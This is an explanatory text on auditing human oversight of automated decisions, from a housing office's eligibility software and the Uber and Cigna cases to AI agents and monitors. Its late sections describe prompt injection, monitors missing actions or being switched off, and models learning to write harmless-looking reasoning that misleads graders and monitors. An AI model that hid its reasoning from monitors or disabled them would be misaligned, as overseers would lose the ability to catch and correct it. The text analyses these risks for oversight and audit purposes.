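| A system that affects people's claims is in the lowest risk class | Who agreed with that classification? | A written reason from someone who doesn't run or pay for the system |

The answers should be documents wherever possible. A manager who describes the missing test in detail may be telling the truth, but the auditor still needs to see the results.

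### Grading the findings

A list of findings is not much use if it doesn't separate serious problems, such as a missing test, from trivial ones, such as a misspelled job title. ISO 19011 lets auditors grade their findings, for instance as major or minor, but leaves the scale to them.

The Dutch audit of 2022 used a more detailed method. The Algemene Rekenkamer explains that the auditors first judged whether each control was effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rated the residual risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk by default, but the auditors could lower the rating if the context or another safeguard justified it. An algorithm did not fully meet the framework if the risk was high on even one important element, so good privacy protection couldn't make up for poor access control. At least two people made each assessment before the whole team discussed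 it, and the audited organisations could comment and send more documents.

The Court chose nine algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use. It tested them on governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and considered ethical questions in all four areas. Three passed, all of them technically simple. They match traffic fines to number plates, check benefit payments, and help decide whether someone is medically fit to drive.

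Six failed. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, the Social Insurance Bank and the tax authority's benefits department, which awards housing benefit, mainly had weak IT controls. They couldn't show, for example, that only authorised staff could access or change the algorithm. The police, the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had problems in several areas. The police had not checked their crime-forecasting system for bias. The other two had outsourced their algorithms without clear agreements on who was responsible for what.

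The state secretary for digitisation, who was the responsible minister, asked officials with IT and privacy duties whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems. The officials said yes. They may have been right, since the Court itself warned that switching off an algorithm creates more manual work, but this meant relying on assurances from the government's own officials. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying and said it would follow progress on its recommendations.

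The audit is less helpful on whether human review works. For a coronavirus support scheme, an official took part in every rejection and looked at the whole application. But nobody had analysed how the decisions compared with the applications, so the Court couldn't tell whether the rejections were justified. Its framework includes a question on whether people can intervene in automated decisions, but none of its questions on governance, models and data, or privacy covers how many errors those people catch. The housing office could therefore do well on all of them even if its caseworkers noticed no errors.

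With that question added, the auditor can use the Court's method to grade what she found in the main record.

| Finding | Grade | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked the provider's 6% error rate on local applicants | Medium | A test on 1,000 local proposals, or a good result in the first quarterly re-check |
| The hold test covered only a weekend and gives no version | Medium | A new test on version 4.1 lasting more than five working days |
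| The office rejected the veto without estimating how many letters would go out unread | Low | Figures on busy days, added to the record |
| The limit of 200 and the decision rule are not in the record | Low | The original memo, attached with a note on when and why |

The auditor first grades the unchecked error rate as a high risk. If caseworkers catch 70 per cent of errors, the office would exceed its limit of 200 at any true error rate above 6.7 per cent, which is only slightly more than the provider's figure. She lowers the grade to medium because the quarterly re-check would reveal many extra wrong refusals, whatever their cause. She records that reason beside the grade, and a colleague must agree with it, because otherwise she could justify lowering the grade of any finding.

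The missing estimate for the veto is a low risk because the office chose the stricter level. If it had chosen the veto with the same gap, families would have borne the consequences and the risk grade would be much higher.

None of the findings is high-risk, so the office can keep using the system while it closes them. The auditor gives the office until the end of May for the new hold test. If the first re-check finds 15 or more wrong refusals among the 500 letters, the unchecked error rate becomes a high-risk finding again.

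## Testing whether practice matches the record

The auditor returns to the housing office in April 2028, after the system has run for a full year. The office has closed her earlier findings, and the head has renewed the approval twice. The auditor now runs an operating test covering the twelve months to 31 March. (An office that kept its logs for only six months, the minimum in the EU's AI Act, could show her half of that period.)

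The auditor starts with the cheap tests. If the staff rota shows that the reviews can't have happened as described, she knows what to look for before paying people to decide hundreds of files again.

### Following one application

In a walkthrough, the auditor picks a refused application at random and follows it from the day it arrived to the day the refusal letter went out, sitting next to the people who handled it. This helps the auditor understand what each log entry means, though one case can't show how often things go wrong.

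Suppose the applicant works in a hotel every summer. A clerk scanned her payslips, the software extracted her income from them and proposed a refusal, and a caseworker opened the proposal at 14:02 and approved it at 14:06. The log also has an "application opened" entry. This entry matters because, according to the record, the software holds each letter until a caseworker has opened the full application.

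The auditor asks the caseworker to open the file again. The first screen shows the software's summary, and the payslips are behind a tab. The software logs "application opened" as soon as the summary loads, so the entry would appear even if nobody clicked the tab. As promised, no letter goes out without a click, but none of the year's 10,000 entries proves that anyone looked at a payslip.

### Do the logs cover every case?

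The auditor starts from the refusal letters, because starting from the log would miss any case the software hadn't logged. The print contractor has a list of every refusal letter it posted, and she matches the reference numbers against the approvals. A letter without an approval is a finding. Matching two electronic lists takes an afternoon, so she doesn't need a sample.

She also looks for things that should have happened and didn't. If nobody touches a file for five working days, it should move to the team leader, and the log should show any file that did not move. The draft European logging standard prEN 18229-1, listed by iTeh Standards, covers such cases because its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur.

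That draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system functioned, so that an authority can verify that it was the version sold and ran within its intended purpose. A provider could meet that definition with a log that barely helps an auditor find out what the caseworker did.

The log may also be missing some overturns. A caseworker who spots a wrong income might correct the figure and rerun the application, and the software might then overwrite the original refusal. The provider says the log keeps both entries. The auditor records this claim and plans a later test that doesn't depend on it.

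### Uber's reviewers in court

Uber's disputes with its drivers show what can happen when an organisation describes human review but can't produce evidence of it. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its risk team used software to detect suspicious behaviour, and two employees had to agree before deactivating an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. Van Helden (2021) explains in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* that the court accepted this procedure as meaningful human involvement.

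Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that their work was much more than a purely symbolic act, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff contacted a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

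In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the ruling, Metikoš (2023) traces the standard to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. Under these guidelines, the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The case was about the drivers' right to information, so the court did not decide whether they had committed fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly rejected requests from three of the four drivers. Eurofound (2023), the EU agency for working conditions, reports that Uber incurred €584,000 in penalty payments in October 2023 for failing to comply.

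The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million in a decision dated 17 August 2026. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case. VinciWorks, a compliance training company, gives the period as 2018 to 2022. Uber says that its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal, according to Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026).

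The two employees in the court case reviewed fraud deactivations. An auditor who checked only their work could have missed the temporary blocks and the low ratings. In the housing office, the auditor would ask whether the software can also suspend a payment or close an incomplete application, and who reviews those actions.

### Hours needed and hours supplied

The record sets aside 2,000 review hours a year, enough for 10,000 proposals at 12 minutes each. It names five caseworkers who share the work. But the rota shows that four of them went back to handling new applications in April 2027. The remaining reviewer has 1,400 hours a year for reviews, after leave, training and meetings. Her average can't exceed

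1,400 × 60 / 10,000 = 8.4 minutes.

The auditor has a finding before she opens any logs. The office had listed "less than 12 minutes of staff time per file" as a review trigger, so it should have reviewed its choice of oversight level a year ago because of the rota change. Nobody did, and the head twice renewed an approval that still named five caseworkers.

An average of 8.4 minutes doesn't prove that the reviews were bad. The reviewer could spend three minutes on each of 7,000 simple files and 21 minutes on each of the other 3,000, which also adds up to 1,400 hours. That might be a sensible way to work, but the office tested a different one.

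The same gap opens when volume rises. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer whose weekly output grows from 1,000 decisions to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. Reviewing every decision would cut the time for each from 12 minutes to 2.4. The insurer instead reviews a smaller and smaller sample, and can still truthfully say it has a human review process.

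### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

A well-known example of this arithmetic comes from American health insurance. In 2023, the news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from the insurer Cigna. Cigna's PxDx system checks whether a patient's diagnosis is one for which the company covers the test or treatment. If it isn't, a company doctor signs off on the denial. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

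One medical director reportedly denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Two months contain roughly 320 working hours, so she had less than ten seconds per claim even if she did nothing else.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In court, it argued that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

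Some patients sued, partly because Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because doctors used the algorithm. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that reading, holding that the plan's wording doesn't allow an algorithm to make the decision while a doctor merely "pushes the button". The court let the claim for breach of fiduciary duty go ahead and dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits. A court considering a motion of this kind generally takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so it did not decide whether the doctors had failed to review the patients' insurance claims.

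The court did look at evidence on one point, whether PxDx had processed the plaintiffs' claims. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this, so the court found that PxDx had never processed those three patients' claims. An auditor should likewise check that a process handled a case before using the case as evidence about that process.

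The case is still open. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 24 August, the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They proposed that the plaintiffs file their brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action on 29 October 2026. The trial is currently scheduled for November 2027. Another class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Review times and what they miss

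The housing office's logs record when the reviewer opened and approved each file. The auditor looks at how the time between the two varies, because an average can hide an afternoon in which the reviewer approved 30 files in 20 minutes. The auditor also breaks the overturns down by hour. Suppose the reviewer handled 10,000 files in the year, half of them after lunch, and made 80 of her 100 overturns before noon. Her overturn rate would be 1.6 per cent in the morning and 0.4 per cent in the afternoon. The reviewer may be tired by the afternoon, or the software may put the most doubtful files at the top of the morning queue, so the auditor checks the order of the queue before drawing a conclusion.

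In an office with several reviewers, she would also compare their overturn rates, but cautiously. If five people each reviewed 2,000 files and had the same underlying overturn rate of 6.1 per cent, one might overturn 101 refusals and another 143 by chance. The comparison also requires the office to assign files at random. A reviewer who specialises in self-employed applicants will overturn more refusals than her colleagues because those files are harder.

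Review times are poor evidence of attention. In eight recorded minutes, a reviewer could have been reading the file or talking on the phone with it open. A reviewer who prints the payslips and reads them on paper will appear idle. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can read three bank statements in four seconds.

Better logs would help up to a point. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks whether an organisation could show, six months later, what a clinician saw when she overrode an AI recommendation, and whether she could still have intervened. Royce Priem replies that nobody can reconstruct these facts afterwards unless something captured them at the time. The housing office could store the screen as it appeared and log each document the caseworker opens, but those records wouldn't show whether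 the caseworker took in what she read.

### Should anyone time the reviewers?

Caseworkers have good reasons to dislike being timed. A manager could use times collected for an audit to discipline slow workers. Caseworkers who know they are being timed may leave files open to look thorough, or hurry to look efficient. It can also seem unfair to time a caseworker when her manager took away four of her colleagues.

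The Cigna case gives some support to the first worry. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Whatever Cigna intended, a doctor who gets such a scorecard could easily conclude that the company wants faster reviews.

In the EU, review times linked to an identifiable employee are personal data, so an office needs a lawful basis for collecting them and can't freely reuse them for another purpose. In Germany, the works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff.

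The auditor's best reply is that she can do the most important check without timing anyone. The limit of 8.4 minutes per file came from a rota and a count of proposals. The limit also helps the caseworker, because it shows that nobody could have given each file the promised 12 minutes.

When an audit looks for patterns by reviewer or hour, the office can replace names with codes that only the auditor can decipher, delete the detailed times after the audit, and agree in writing that managers won't use those times in appraisals. It should consult the staff or their representatives before it starts. These safeguards work less well here because there is only one reviewer, so any code would obviously refer to her. The auditor should therefore keep the hourly figures in the audit working papers and report on the staffing instead.

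The objection is right about giving such data to managers, but it is a much weaker reason not to audit, because families who lose their homes also have a stake in whether anyone read their applications.

### What 100 overturns can mean

Under the record's assumptions, caseworkers would overturn about 608 refusals a year, 420 wrong ones and 188 correct ones. The logs contain 100 overturns. If the software still proposes 600 wrong refusals, the detection rate is at most 100 out of 600, or 17 per cent, and it is lower if any of the overturns were mistakes.

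But the software may now make fewer errors, even though the provider hasn't changed the version. For example, the office might have introduced a form that asks applicants for their income month by month. If the reviewer still catches 70 per cent of errors and all her overturns were right, 100 overturns would mean about 143 wrong proposals a year, an error rate of 1.4 per cent.

This can't be the whole explanation. In the seeded-error test, caseworkers overturned about 2 per cent of the correct refusals. At that rate, they would overturn 200 refusals a year even if the software never made a mistake. So either the reviewer objects less readily than the caseworkers did in the test, the reviewer is better at recognising correct refusals, or the log is missing some overturns.

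The general relation is

overturn rate = *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*,

where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, and *H* and *F* are the shares of wrong and correct proposals that reviewers overturn. The auditor knows only the left-hand side, and many combinations of the three unknowns produce the same result. For this reason, no overturn rate is good in itself. A low rate can reflect accurate software or inattentive reviewers, while a rate of 20 per cent might mean that the reviewers are alert, but also that the office should never have bought the software.

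Setting a target for overturns would make matters worse. Suppose the head tells the reviewer to bring her overturns up to the expected 608. She could do this by overturning another 508 refusals at random. If 500 of the 9,900 refusals she upheld were wrong, she would catch about 26 of them and grant aid to 482 applicants who don't qualify. The overturn rate would match the record, but the share of wrong refusals she caught would rise only from 17 to 21 per cent. She could also meet the target by overturning refusals for trivial reasons and reinstating them the next day.

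Statistics on overturns are still worth keeping. Insurance Thought Leadership notes that NIST guidance recommends them. The publication also suggests treating a spike in overrides as a reason for closer scrutiny. A sudden fall deserves the same scrutiny.

A low number of appeals isn't reassuring either. ProPublica reported that Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. A later ProPublica article, on a congressional inquiry, covered a different Cigna process, which approves treatments in advance for older patients. Members appealed about one in five of those denials, and about 80 per cent of the appealed denials were overturned. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so 80 per cent isn't an estimate of the overall error rate. But it suggests that an organisation can't assume people who don't appeal agree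 with the decision.

### Interviews without the manager

The auditor next interviews the reviewer without the reviewer's team leader present. The auditor asks about specific events, such as the last refusal the reviewer rejected and what happened afterwards, because a general question like "Do you feel able to reject proposals?" would probably get a polite yes.

A reviewer might explain that approving a refusal takes one click, but rejecting one means filling in a form that takes 15 minutes. She has an average of 8.4 minutes per file, so each rejection uses up the time for almost two others. She therefore rejects a refusal only when she is certain it is wrong. Caseworkers can still reject any proposal without asking a manager, as documented, but the form discourages them from doing so. The auditor confirms how long the form takes by watching her complete one.

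A report about one reviewer can't keep that person anonymous, so the auditor should also speak to the four caseworkers who left the work and the two substitutes. She can then attribute a complaint about the form to "caseworkers". She also asks to see how the office evaluates its staff. If the appraisal form counts cleared files but not errors caught, she can cite it to support what people told her.

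### Trying the stop function

According to the record, any caseworker can halt all refusal letters from her screen. Nobody used this function during the year, so the office doesn't know whether it works. The auditor has the staff try it first in a test copy of the system, where a mistake can't affect anyone.

She then arranges a live test with the head for a quiet morning and agrees on an end time beforehand. The office handles about 40 refusals a day, so stopping for an hour delays about five letters. Delaying a refusal letter for an hour does little harm, but she makes sure that letters granting aid still go out. She asks the reviewer to stop the system without help, and checks:

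- how long it takes her to find the function
- whether letters she has already approved, but which the contractor hasn't printed, also stop
- whether the log records who stopped the system and when
- whether any unapproved letters go out when the head restarts it

The test should cover what happens while the system is off. Caseworkers are then supposed to decide applications by hand, which takes 15 minutes each. The one reviewer has 5.6 hours a day, enough for 22 applications, so the queue would grow by about 18 a day. She can stop the software at any time, but the growing queue gives her a strong reason not to. Even if the stop button works, the office may be unable to keep the software off for more than a few days.

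### Deciding 300 files again

The auditor strongly suspects that the reviewer misses most of the errors, but she can't yet rule out that the software has improved. To find out, she has experienced caseworkers from another city decide 300 randomly chosen cases in which the reviewer upheld a refusal. The caseworkers don't see the software's proposal, its summary, or the reviewer's decision.

The office has re-checked 500 approved refusals every quarter, as it promised, and has never found 15 wrong ones, the number that would trigger a review. But the colleague who did the re-checks could see both the proposal and the approval, so she may have gone along with them just as the reviewer did.

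| Explanation for the 100 logged overturns | Share of upheld refusals that are wrong | Expected among 300 |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer catches at most 17% of errors | At least 5.1% | About 15 or more |
| Caseworkers still catch 70%, but the log has lost most overturns | 1.9% | About 6 |
| The software makes far fewer errors, and the reviewer catches 70% | 0.4% | About 1 |

If all 300 files were refusals, the caseworkers deciding them blind would soon realise it and lean towards refusing. The auditor therefore mixes in the 100 refusals that the reviewer overturned and 100 applications that the office granted. The overturned files also show whether those 100 decisions were right. Each file contains only the documents that the office had on the day it decided, since a payslip that arrived later could make a reasonable decision look careless.

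The caseworkers who decide the files make mistakes too. If one caseworker wrongly granted aid in 2 per cent of the correct refusals, she would add almost six false "errors" to the 300, enough to make a good reviewer look bad. So two caseworkers decide each file separately, and a third, who is also blind, settles any disagreement. At 15 minutes a file, the two spend 250 hours on the 500 files, which is a lot of time but less than the 600 review hours the office saved by not keeping its promise.

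Chance also affects the result. With an expected count of 6, the auditor might find 3 or 9 wrong refusals, and with an expected count of 15, she might find 10 or 20. She decides in advance to treat ten or more as evidence of weak detection. If caseworkers really caught 70 per cent of errors, she would raise a false alarm about 7 per cent of the time. If they caught 17 per cent, she would miss the problem about 6 per cent of the time.

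Finding no wrong refusals in a sample of 300 wouldn't prove that there were none. If a share *p* of the upheld refusals is wrong, the probability of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent were wrong. An error rate of 1 per cent would still affect 99 of 9,900 families a year.

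Suppose the caseworkers find 14 wrong refusals, or 4.7 per cent of the sample, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.8 to 7.7 per cent. Across all 9,900 upheld refusals, that implies about 460 wrong ones, with a range of about 280 to 760. Adding the 100 overturns gives about 560 wrong proposals a year, so the software is roughly as inaccurate as the provider said at the start. Even if every overturn was right, the reviewer catches about 18 per cent of the errors, and at most 27 per cent within that interval.

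### What the office has to do next

The head had signed a statement that the office would not use the system on these terms if tests showed a detection rate of 40 per cent. The rate is now well below that, so by her own rule she has to suspend the proposals. Caseworkers will then have to decide every application by hand, which takes 2,500 hours a year, and she will have to bring back some of the four caseworkers straight away.

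During the suspension, the office can fix the practice. Restoring 12 minutes per file takes 600 more hours a year than the reviewer has now. But the loss of 3.6 minutes probably doesn't explain a fall from 70 to 18 per cent on its own, so the office should also put the payslips on the first screen and shorten the rejection form. It should then run a new seeded-error test before it switches the proposals back on, because otherwise it would again be assuming that its reviewers can do the job.

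The office could change the oversight level instead. If caseworkers wrote every decision themselves, they would need 2,500 hours a year, as they did during the suspension. Lighter oversight would fit within the 1,400 hours, but it wouldn't meet the office's limit of 200 wrong refusals. For example, if the reviewer read only the 2,500 files with irregular incomes and caught every error in them, the 200 errors in the other files would still use up the whole limit.

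None of this helps the 460 or so families the office has already refused by mistake. Reopening all 9,900 files would take almost 2,500 hours. The office can begin with the files with irregular incomes, which would take about 625 hours and should uncover most of the errors. It should also write to every refused family and offer a new review, because most of them won't appeal on their own.

The easiest response would be to edit the staffing entry to read "one caseworker, about 8 minutes per file". Practice would then match that entry, and the office might pass its next operating test. But to keep the record honest, the office would also have to raise the recorded residual risk from 180 wrong refusals a year to about 460, more than twice the limit, and the head would have to sign for them.

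## Records for AI agents and frontier developers

The housing office could choose one oversight level for the eligibility software because only one kind of output matters, a proposed refusal. Suppose the office now buys an AI agent to order beds and cookers for the families it rehouses. The agent compares prices, fills baskets, emails suppliers and pays them. It uses tools, meaning the programs and accounts it can operate, and a single order might take 60 actions.

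"Human-in-the-loop" describes this arrangement poorly because it could mean that a person approves every action or only the payment. Approving every action would take almost seven hours a day, since 20 orders produce 1,200 requests and each takes 20 seconds. If the person approves only the payment, the label doesn't cover the other 59 actions in each order, including emails in which the agent may already have promised a supplier something.

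Small errors also add up over many steps. If the agent gets each action right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it completes all 60 actions without a mistake in 55 per cent of orders (0.99⁶⁰). This estimate is pessimistic, because agents correct some of their own mistakes. But an officer who sees only the final basket can't tell that the agent misread the size of the flat 40 steps earlier, so the approval screen should show the family's original request next to the order.

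### Levels by type of action

The office can instead group the agent's actions by the harm they can do and whether they are reversible, then choose an oversight level for each group.

| Type of action | Example | Oversight level | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Compares prices, looks up past orders | Human-out-of-the-loop, with a log | The agent carries on |
| Reversible change | Fills a basket, updates the stock list | Human-on-the-loop: the purchasing officer reviews changes every Friday and can undo them | The change stands |
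| Payment or outside message | Pays for a bed, emails a supplier | Human-in-the-loop: the officer approves each one | Nothing leaves the office |
| Irreversible change | Signs a contract without a right to cancel, deletes purchase records | Human-in-control: the agent may only prepare a draft | Nothing happens |

With one payment and one email per order, the officer now has 40 approvals a day instead of 1,200. At three minutes each, they take two hours.

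The table is not enough by itself, because powers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read applicants' files and write to suppliers could send them a family's medical details. Reading can also expose the agent to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, worries more about this than about agents accidentally deleting the wrong files. The record should therefore list which powers the agent never has at the same time.

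If the office later lets the agent spend up to €200 per order without approval, it also needs a daily limit. Otherwise, the agent could place 40 orders of €190 and spend €7,600 without approval. The office should build both limits into the agent's account, because the agent might overspend even if instructed not to.

Singapore's government published guidance on such choices in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. It is a best-practice guide, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026), a law-firm summary. It covers organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them, according to another firm's briefing, Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Mode AI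 Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

FutureCIO, a technology news site, reports that under the framework an organisation selects suitable uses, limits the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and defines significant checkpoints that require human approval. An office that follows the framework would need to document all of these. Khatri, Seetoh and Huang (2026), lawyers at Baker McKenzie, advise organisations to start defining permission boundaries immediately. They also say the framework covers technical controls and the responsibility of end users. The housing office's table doesn't cover end users, so the office should add what a caseworker must check before she sends the agent a request.

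### How often people approve what agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the AI company's models, including some through Claude Code, an agent that writes software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 per cent of the time, and those with 750 sessions used it more than 40 per cent of the time.

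Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) The researchers conclude that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, though they acknowledge that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks. The data don't include the share of the agent's mistakes that these users caught.

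The researchers also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other organisations had built on Anthropic's models. A human appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of the actions, and this share fell from 87 per cent on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex. The researchers treat these figures as upper bounds because Claude, the Anthropic model that classified the actions, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Of all the actions, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

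Anthropic argues from this that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because that would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its argument is persuasive at 1,200 requests a day. It is much weaker for the few actions that matter most. If 0.8 per cent of the purchasing agent's actions were irreversible, an officer would have about ten requests a day to review and could read them properly. Nearly half of the actions in the sample were also in software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works, but they can't test a bed order that way.

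Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a figure that users approve 93 per cent of agents' permission requests. Like the caseworkers' overturn rate, this figure is ambiguous, because the requests could be good or the users could be tired. The office would need a seeded-error test to find out which.

### When another AI does the monitoring

If people can't watch 1,200 actions a day, another AI might be able to. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces approval prompts with an AI check. Willison considers this better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but points out that it would not have prevented the action in 11 per cent of cases.

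For an AI monitor, as for any other safeguard, the record should include how often it misses harmful actions and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose the purchasing agent takes 300,000 actions a year, of which 300 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions finds 270 and misses 30. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless actions, it raises about 3,000 false alarms. The officer then gets about 13 alerts each working day, and only one in twelve is real. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes more than two hours a day, and she may well start dismissing them unread.

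A seeded-error test can also measure both rates for a monitor. Even if the monitor catches all 30 planted actions, its true miss rate could be almost 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The choice of test cases matters too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI then added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the misses low-severity. The replay is useful evidence about known failures, but it can't show how the monitor handles new ones, which were the reason OpenAI built it.

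A detection rate also applies only to the actions that reach the monitor. Two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only 75 to 94 per cent of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If a monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions it checks but checks only that share of the traffic, it catches 68 to 85 per cent overall, assuming that harmful actions are no more common in the unchecked traffic.

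The monitor should be independent of the model it watches. Two models from the same provider might both accept the same forged invoice. A monitor from another provider may help, and the office can check by planting errors and counting how many both models miss. The agent must not be able to change the monitor's settings or choose which actions the monitor sees. METR and Redwood found two settings at OpenAI that could switch off monitoring for new agents.

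Training can also undermine independence. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works. If the automated graders that score the model in training can also see this reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the graders. A deployer can't check whether the provider did this, so the record has to rely on the provider's statement and should label it as such.

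Finally, the record has to state who must respond to alerts and by when. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In serious cases, its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

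That leaves up to an hour between the concern and the pause. The purchasing agent can take about 150 actions in that time, which is tolerable if they are price comparisons but not if they are payments. A monitor this slow can support the officer's approval of payments but can't replace it.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, write their own records, which cover the risks of whole models, including the agents that their own staff use.

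Under version 3.4 of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes possible catastrophes, what the company's models can do, the safeguards, and the remaining risk, and must explain why the benefits justify that risk.

Staff experts draft the report. It is then approved by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

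Outside review is compulsory if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a specified degree and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether a report meets the second condition. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may already have acted by the time they publish.

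METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's documents from February 2026. In the first, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR (2026) received an unredacted version and found the reasoning weak in several places. It disagreed mainly about how reliably the alignment assessment would reveal a model's harmful tendencies. For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

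The second was Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy, which argued in one section that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence didn't support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

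METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release supported that conclusion. Its finding was therefore about the record rather than the conclusion. An auditor of the housing office could reach the same kind of finding about the rejected veto.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed that filters against biological-weapons requests had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

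The February report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has now corrected its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". Outside readers could not have found the gap by checking the report's reasoning, because the platforms weren't in it. An auditor therefore needs a list of every route by which people reach a model, from a source other than the risk report.

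The Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) argues that it should request one next time at the latest. Anthropic had Claude review a draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. In 24 minutes, Claude produced three criticisms, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called them fair and published them. Such specific criticism is valuable, but, as Claude pointed out, an Anthropic model isn't an independent reviewer of Anthropic's assessment of its own models.

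### OpenAI's safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI offers guidelines for writing a safety case before training a model, rather than a finished case for a particular model. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases like the Nimrod's (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*).

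The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and not later use of the model by staff or customers. They recommend keeping unalterable transcripts of the agents' actions, which would give an auditor much better evidence than a log that the agent or its developers could edit.

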